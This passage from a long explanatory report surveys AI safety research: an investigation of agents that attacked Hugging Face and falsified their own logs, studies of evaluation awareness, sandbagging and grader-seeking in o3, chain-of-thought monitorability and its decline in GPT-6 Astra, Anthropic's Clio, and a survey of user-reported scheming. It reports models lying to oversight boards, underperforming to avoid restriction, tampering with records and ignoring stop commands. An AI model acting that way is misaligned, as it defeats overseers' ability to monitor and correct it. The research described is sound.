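The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the sweep missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board. A more ambitious falsification might also leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they would expect to have seen intermediate cases as well, but they can't rule it out.

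Most transcript analysis assumes that the log accurately records what the agent did, and the finding undermines that assumption. CAISI's reviewers relied on it when they looked for cheating, as did METR when it tested its detectors, even where they distrusted the agent's own account. If an agent can change the log, a more accurate classifier doesn't help, because the record it classifies may be false. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

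Records from outside the agents' environment are another safeguard. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and also used language models to analyse them, according to a passage from its incident report in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack. A victim's log can show whether an action in a transcript took place, though it contains nothing about the agents' reasoning.

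### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to see

Shortly before the investigation, METR published a list of the access that outside researchers need after a serious incident. Readers can compare The Decoder's summary of that list with the access the investigators received.

| Access METR asked for | Access in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM, which produced about 95% of the activity |
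| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for agents that used the board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, so even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not rerun a situation with one detail changed, as Docent's users can, to test what had caused an agent to join the attack. They could describe what the agents did and wrote, but had few ways to test explanations for it.

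The two sides had agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of ExploitGym. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The agreement left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. It also excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

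The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They took no payment apart from the API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The private version of the report contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase and any part they were unsure of. As a result, outsiders can't check most of the evidence about motives in its original wording. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see whether the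 investigators objected to a redaction, but have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

### Criticism of the terms

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research and was close to the investigation, told The Indian Express that it had covered a small part of the events and arguably not the most important one. He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, compared AI companies with the nuclear and aviation industries, which also have secrets to protect but give outsiders access to their systems.

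Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggested another limit, that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly. The investigation partly supports this. People could not have read the transcripts, but they could measure how complete the collection was and how accurate its timestamps were, because they could check both against external information. They had no such check for the agents' motives or for how rare deception was.

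Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their independence was under pressure. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also praise OpenAI for involving them while its own investigation was still under way and for supplying more records when they asked.

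METR had recognised beforehand that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In six days at OpenAI, the investigators established facts including the number of agents involved, the scale of their cooperation and the falsification of records. Their findings don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the causes, because nobody asked them to assess that or gave them the means to do so.

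OpenAI has since arranged longer assessments. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that the agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, and METR's assessment will be narrower than it had proposed.

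Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what it may publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

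## Reading chains of thought across training runs

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack inferred the agents' motives largely from their chains of thought, without knowing how well that text explained what the agents did. Apollo Research has studied this problem with OpenAI, which let it read raw chains of thought from several stages of training of the reasoning model o3. Users normally see only a summary. Bronson Schoen, who does much of Apollo's reading, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that these summaries are often euphemistic.

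Researchers can catch some misbehaviour from actions alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many highly destructive actions are incriminating in themselves. Sandbagging is harder to catch this way, as METR found when it hid the chains of thought from its detectors, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one.

Apollo could also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. This let Apollo see when a habit appeared and whether safety training later changed it.

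### From reading to counting

Schoen reads chains of thought in many kinds of transcript, mainly to learn how models approach a situation rather than to catch them doing something wrong. He follows up whatever doesn't make sense. During o3's training, for example, the model would be given a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), write for pages about the test, correctly identify its purpose, and then choose the answer that failed it.

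To find out how common this was, the researchers used an automated grader to label transcripts for "alignment evaluation awareness", meaning that the model states in its chain of thought that it may be in a test of its alignment. A typical example is "This looks like a test of alignment". Some cases were ambiguous. The grader applied the label to one chain of thought because the model remarked that tasks in "this game" usually involve an ethical decision. The researchers think this was probably a grading error.

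Apollo and OpenAI published the results in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The share of alignment-test transcripts with the label rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the run was part of o3's reinforcement learning. It was meant to improve the model's abilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment tests.

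The rate stayed at zero throughout on tests of ability, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. It also did not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when researchers asked it directly. The rise therefore seems to reflect a greater tendency to mention tests rather than a greater ability to recognise them.

These mentions matter because they go with changes in behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. In the same study, safety training at least doubled the rate of awareness, which made this harder to rule out.

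### Reasoning about graders and reward

In one of Apollo's tests, a model fills in a survey about which upgrades a future copy of itself should receive. It then has to send the same answers to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In the interview, Schoen discusses a transcript from o3's training in which the model wrote that this was obviously a disguised test of deception, then lied to the board anyway.

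Other chains of thought on this test were about a possible hidden check that would compare the two sets of answers, or about which answers would earn the most reward. The evaluation-awareness label fitted these poorly. The model used words such as "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, and it sometimes recognised a test but misjudged what the test rewarded.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore counted a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether it thinks it is being tested or working for a customer. A language model labelled the transcripts, using one general definition of metagaming and others written for particular tests.

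Metagaming rose during o3's training on tests of both alignment and ability. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since on one test the share of transcripts with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In a test of sandbagging, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a control version, they told it that scoring below the threshold would do so. Mentions of being evaluated rose significantly only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

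Safety training came after this stage, and its effect varied by test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released version of o3:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
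| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not stated | not stated |

In Log Falsification, the model almost stopped falsifying records and almost stopped writing about oversight. It may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may still take oversight into account without writing about it. The figures would be the same in both cases, and the researchers say they are working on ways to tell them apart.

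Metagaming rarely appeared in the text during ordinary use. Human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal coding tool and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures are lower bounds because the reviewers saw only what an automated monitor had flagged.

### Testing the reasoning by changing a belief

Counting what models write can't establish why they act. In about half or more of the sandbagging transcripts in some of Apollo's tests, the model gave at least five reasons for underperforming, such as confusion about the instructions or a belief that the user wanted it. The researchers then removed possible reasons from the scenario one at a time. The Cognitive Revolution quotes Schoen's conclusion that the model underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake. The real reason was hard to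 pick out from the text because the model gave it alongside several others that made no difference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) builds a general method on the same principle. A model that is trying to please its grader should act differently when it believes the grader rewards something else. To change that belief, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. They did not rely on a statement in the prompt because the model might not believe it or might recognise the setup.

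Each comparison used two copies of the model. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The grader and leadership had to differ because otherwise a model that read about the grader's preference might infer that its developers shared it. Following that preference would then be consistent with trying to do what the developers wanted.

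Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise in 40% of runs, and the other copy did so in 24%. At the late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each rate comes from about 300 runs.

The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when they averaged results across 14 coding tests. The trend was weak or absent when the documents set two authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. In an earlier check with models trained to please a known authority, the method correctly identified that authority each time on short programming tasks.

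The invented documents may still have side effects. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the version OpenAI released.

On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at satisfying it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted on the grader's presumed wishes without having written about them. Højmark and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can be good evidence of reward-seeking but is not a reliable way to measure it.

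### Predicting behaviour from the text

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Nobody has a practical way to measure this fully. OpenAI instead measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

An incomplete chain of thought can support good predictions. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

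OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process evaluation, experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that could prove a result. The monitor must identify which steps the model took.
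- In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can check some property of the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor must predict it.

The researchers also varied what the monitor could read. It received only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. If a monitor catches 80% and clears 90%, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

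*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the metric, explains that g-mean separates monitorability from how often a model misbehaves. F1, the measure that Inspect Scout reports, depends on both. The monitor in the example above has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the runs contain misbehaviour but only 0.14 if one run in a hundred does, because false alarms then outnumber real cases. Its g-mean² is 0.72 in both cases. Developers comparing models that misbehave at different rates need a score that doesn't depend on those rates, though a team reviewing the flags still needs to know how many are false.

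Intervention evaluations also need to correct for answers the model would have given without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of those answers. We shouldn't expect the monitor to find signs of the hint in the other quarter.

### What made models easier or harder to monitor

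In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers. This is the strongest evidence that chains of thought are useful even though they are incomplete. However, results were poor on one test of sycophancy, so the overall result does not apply to every behaviour.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and found that a small model with long reasoning could roughly match a larger one with short reasoning while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and sometimes means slightly less ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

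The researchers also improved monitoring by asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy", and letting the monitor read the new chain of thought. This helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. Similarly, UK AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability on average. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose early and then stayed about level, with some exceptions. For example, on a set of hard science questions with a hint in the prompt, the model could answer with less reasoning, and its chains of thought became shorter and less informative over training. OpenAI also warned that it could not rule out a decline at larger scales from only two runs.

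One apparent decline was a statistical error. Late in training, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, but the monitor's score on a sandbagging test fell as if the model had begun to leave its intentions out of the text. The researchers had kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have an effect, after running each question only 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. When the true effect is zero, about half of such comparisons come out positive by chance, so the monitor lost points for failing to find sandbagging that had not happened.

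Guan and colleagues corrected this by splitting the runs of each question in two. They used one part to decide whether the effect was large enough to count and the other to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first part could not inflate the score. With this method, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified from about training step 600 onwards, and they no longer report a score for those steps.

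### Four objections to written reasoning

Models may leave important reasoning out of their chains of thought. The promise-breaking and coding results above depend on behaviour alone, but the counts of final actions show that some grader-seeking goes unmentioned. Activation monitors have also found signs that models were aware of graders when the text showed no sign of it. As with the sweeps in the Hugging Face investigation, such omissions weaken findings that a behaviour was absent much more than findings that it occurred.

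Another worry is that a model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. Schoen says that reasoning often changes to fit whatever earns reward, and he cites research in which models produced more motivated reasoning as the rewarded behaviour moved further from their stated principles. Monitors also became easier to fool. A monitor can still use a rationalisation to predict the action, because the action usually follows from it, but the rationalisation gives a misleading account of the cause. Intervention evaluations are valuable for this problem because the researchers control the cause and know what the monitor should have found.

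The language in chains of thought can change during training. As o3 trained, words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" became far more frequent than in ordinary web text. Some words also changed meaning. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to somebody judging the model from outside the task, and "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, came to stand for almost anything to do with deception or testing. A keyword count would therefore measure different things at different checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms.

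Schoen estimates that some of the terms make sense about a third of the time. He thinks they are closer to a person's shorthand notes than to deliberate concealment. The model used the terms even more often on ordinary science questions than on alignment tests, where it would have had more to conceal, which supports this view. A sceptic can often find an innocent reading of an ambiguous passage, and Schoen says that checking for such readings was probably the most time-consuming part of the September 2025 study.

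The last objection is that if developers reward chains of thought for looking good, models may learn to produce acceptable text without changing what they do. For this reason Schoen worries less about messy reasoning than about reasoning that reads well, though he acknowledges that the link is imperfect. OpenAI says it tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The danger was already widely recognised in July 2025, when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called monitoring chains of thought a "new and fragile" opportunity. Korbak, Balesni and their colleagues came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo, UK AISI and other organisations, and Gizmodo notes that they included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

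Schoen calls chain-of-thought monitoring "necessary but not sufficient". Without it, researchers would have to infer a model's reasons from its actions and activations. Even with full access to the chains of thought, their length is a growing problem. He estimates that those in a recent UK AISI cybersecurity test ran to about 100 million tokens per attempt, which would take two and a half working years to read. He also says that the models used to summarise such text often miss what is strange about it.

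### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day it released Astra, reported that the new model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

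OpenAI ran both models through the December 2025 evaluations, with some additions. Astra's score was lower at most lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it read everything. The score was higher when the monitor read only actions, partly because Astra's final answers were more open about using a hint. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to monitor errors.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less than Sol at the same effort setting and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. This supports the view that a monitor mainly needs enough text, but that is not very reassuring if newer models need to write less to reason. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning.

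Length does not fully explain how hard a chain of thought is to monitor. In one test, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical argument. The monitor struggled to detect the influence even when the chain of thought was long. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as routine code cleanup, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

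The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have biased the comparison. It read its own kind of text in one case and another model's in the other, and its own may have been easier for it to interpret. Some single-test results also rest on very few cases, and one difference was due to two missed detections.

OpenAI stresses that its concerns about Astra come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol does. However, the standard scores dropped in tests without such an instruction. The evidence for better behaviour also depends partly on evaluations that Astra may have recognised as tests.

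Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, and Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, given its awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period. The awareness figures include only what the model wrote down, and a model that writes less may leave more of its awareness out.

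OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, but it is fairly confident that it didn't directly train the chain of thought to any significant degree. It is investigating whether it can reverse the change and whether monitors that read activations could help. If later models decline as much again, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

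## Studying deployed assistants through user conversations and public posts

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so researchers also need to know what models do in ordinary use. Developers hold millions of conversations that show this, but these include private details about health, business and family that users did not intend researchers to read. In December 2024 Anthropic published a method for studying such conversations without having people read them. Researchers outside these companies have no access to the conversations, so some study public posts in which users report strange behaviour by AI systems.

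### From one conversation to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's "Claude insights and observations" system, which uses Claude models to read conversations, groups similar ones and gives analysts a description of each group. The analysts don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Docent later applied similar clustering to agent transcripts, but Clio must also keep personal details from the analysts.

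Marta, an invented user, runs a bakery. She asks Claude for a firm letter to her flour supplier, which has delivered late three times. While they revise the letter, she adds that the supplier must be trying to ruin her. Claude tells her she is absolutely right and finishes the letter.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A program counts the messages. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracts the other facets by answering questions about the conversation, such as which language the user wrote in, what the user wanted, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.

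For open-ended questions, the prompt limits the answer to two sentences and prohibits names, places and other identifying details. The answer for Marta might be that the user wants a firm letter to a supplier about late deliveries. It leaves out her name, the town and the mill.

Another model converts this summary into an embedding of 768 numbers, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

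Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, names and describes the rest. For each cluster, it reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so that the name fits the cluster but not its neighbours. Marta's cluster might get the name "Write complaint letters to business suppliers" and a two-sentence description. A further check removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

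A large dataset can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups the cluster names into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to one of the remaining categories and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. Marta's cluster might belong to "Draft business correspondence", which belongs to "Help with writing and communication".

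Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without the size limits or the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace its results to individual accounts. Clio once found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them.

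### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps separately by hand and then tested the whole system on synthetic conversations with known topics.

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Cluster membership | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |
| Recovering ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% accurate |
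| Recovering harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% accurate |

Half of the 200 real conversations were ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and the other half were chosen at random. In the random half, which better represents ordinary use, 93% of the summaries were accurate. The most common fault was that summaries of long conversations omitted some of the user's requests.

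For the synthetic test, the team chose 20 ordinary topics, and Claude wrote conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing.

The 94% comes from a fairly easy version of the task. Clio had the list of correct topics, and each topic had nearly a thousand conversations, so the test is weak evidence of how well it handles rare subjects. Claude also invented the test conversations, which may be easier for it to summarise than real ones. When Clio devised the top categories itself, the team judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category that combined complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

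Processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would have cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. Extracting the attributes would account for $45 of that, because only that step involves reading every conversation in full.

### Testing the privacy protections

Anthropic measured privacy with a model that scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a sample of 5,000 raw conversations, about 10% scored 1 or 2. The share fell to about 1.5% after the summary step, and no cluster description scored below 4. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details that the team inserted.

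That test covers accidental leaks in normal traffic but not a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that an attacker could extract private medical details from synthetic conversations in a local copy of Clio, despite its layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

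Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filters will be enough without a formal guarantee. One such guarantee, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Anthropic's team considered it but found it difficult to apply to a system that produces detailed written descriptions.

### What clusters leave out

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It deliberately removes clusters below a size limit. A rare conversation can also be hidden in a large cluster, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. If ten conversations in a cluster of 1,000 contain dangerous requests, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is among the 50 summaries Claude reads to name the cluster. Even if one or two are, the name is supposed to reflect most of the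 cluster.

Marta's conversation shows a different kind of loss. The summary omits her suspicion about the mill and Claude's agreement because the summariser was asked only what she had requested, so even a perfect summariser would have left them out. To study how Claude treats such suspicions, researchers have to ask a different question about the original conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent or show what users did after a conversation ended. They recommend treating its output as leads that need further checking.

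### Measuring what Claude does to its users

Later studies used Clio's methods to analyse Claude's side of the conversation. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values Claude expresses when a question has no purely factual answer. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to select the 308,210 that called for judgement.

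Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each conversation. For example, if Claude advised an unhappy employee to reshape their own role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 distinct values, the most common being helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, usually when users wanted something that Anthropic's rules probably prohibited.

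Human reviewers found that the filter was 94% accurate and that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. The extractor could still share blind spots with the model whose responses it analysed, because 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparisons between Claude and its users also need care, because Huang and colleagues counted values that Claude merely implied but, to protect privacy, counted users' values only when users stated them. This helps explain why they found values expressed by Claude in almost every conversation but none expressed by the user in more than half.

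In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 to find ones that could leave people less able to run their own lives. They looked for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. They measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do.

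Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Opus 4.5 would probably have given Marta's conversation at least a mild rating for reality distortion, because Claude endorsed her suspicion without evidence. In the study, Claude most often risked distorting reality by agreeing with the user, and the distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking.

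Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two risks were rarer. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In some conversations the harm had visibly occurred, such as when users sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it. Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval: 0.045% to 0.052%). Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice won't return to the chat to say so.

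The narrow interval reflects only sampling error, which hardly matters with 1.5 million conversations. Classifier errors matter more. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything mild would meet it on every conversation that people had not rated severe. The first filter also removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which makes the measured rates a little too low.

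Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the rise to the new models, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and the kind of person who does so may have changed. Users gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

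### Searching X for reports of scheming

Outside researchers can't draw a random sample of conversations from a company's servers, but they can collect what users choose to publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, did this with funding from UK AISI for *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of users or developers. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or contrary to what people wanted, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop can count.

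They searched X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that contained an AI term, such as a model's name, and either a word for misbehaviour, such as "sabotage", or an expression of shock, such as "yikes". Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, since these can show the exchange itself and not only the user's account of it.

| Stage | Number remaining |
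|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A cheap model first screened the posts, with instructions to keep a post when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, to assume an ordinary mistake where scheming was uncertain, and to penalise jokes, advertising and cases in which the user had provoked the behaviour.

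Software grouped posts about the same event by comparing their wording, the product and the action they described. The researchers then reviewed every group of three or more posts. One event, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

In the only incident that scored 8, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's proposed code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. In another case, a coding agent asked a second model to transcribe a video and, when it refused, falsely claimed that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. A third agent pretended for seven hours to be a more capable model that it had failed to start.

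Most of the evidence was weaker. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means that there were clear signs of misbehaviour but the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, may have happened because the agent misunderstood an instruction. It is hard to tell from one screenshot whether an agent lied about saving a file or wrongly believed it had done so.

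### How the researchers checked the count

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the team compared nine models' scores with the experts' combined scores. The team measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, gives large disagreements more weight, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined scores at 0.77, the highest of the nine models.

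This supports the choice of model, but it doesn't establish how many of the 698 incidents are real. The researchers selected the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the sample does not resemble the 183,420 posts the model had to score. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a passing score to one harmless post in 200, it would produce about 900 false reports, roughly as many as the study found. Fifty-two posts are far too few to rule out an error rate that low. Checking a random sample of the 895 would show roughly how many were genuine.

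The merging of duplicates also has some errors. During the manual review, the researchers split a group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, though by their own description two were later reports of events already on the list and another was a round-up of incidents involving several products. Such mistakes probably change the total only slightly.

Fake screenshots are harder to deal with. The researchers used the scoring prompt to check for signs of implausibility and followed up some cases, but they did not contact everyone who had posted. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a sudden increase can help regulators decide where to look.

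### Testing the fivefold rise

The study counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. The rise has four possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What the study did | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Models misbehaved more often | No direct test | Run older and newer models on the same tasks |
| People used agents more | Listed new products but had no usage figures | Divide incidents by the number of agent sessions each month |
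| People posted more about AI | Compared the rise with two broader groups of posts | Repeat the comparison on other platforms |
| Users became more alert to such behaviour | Acknowledged the possibility | Follow a fixed group of users who share all their sessions |

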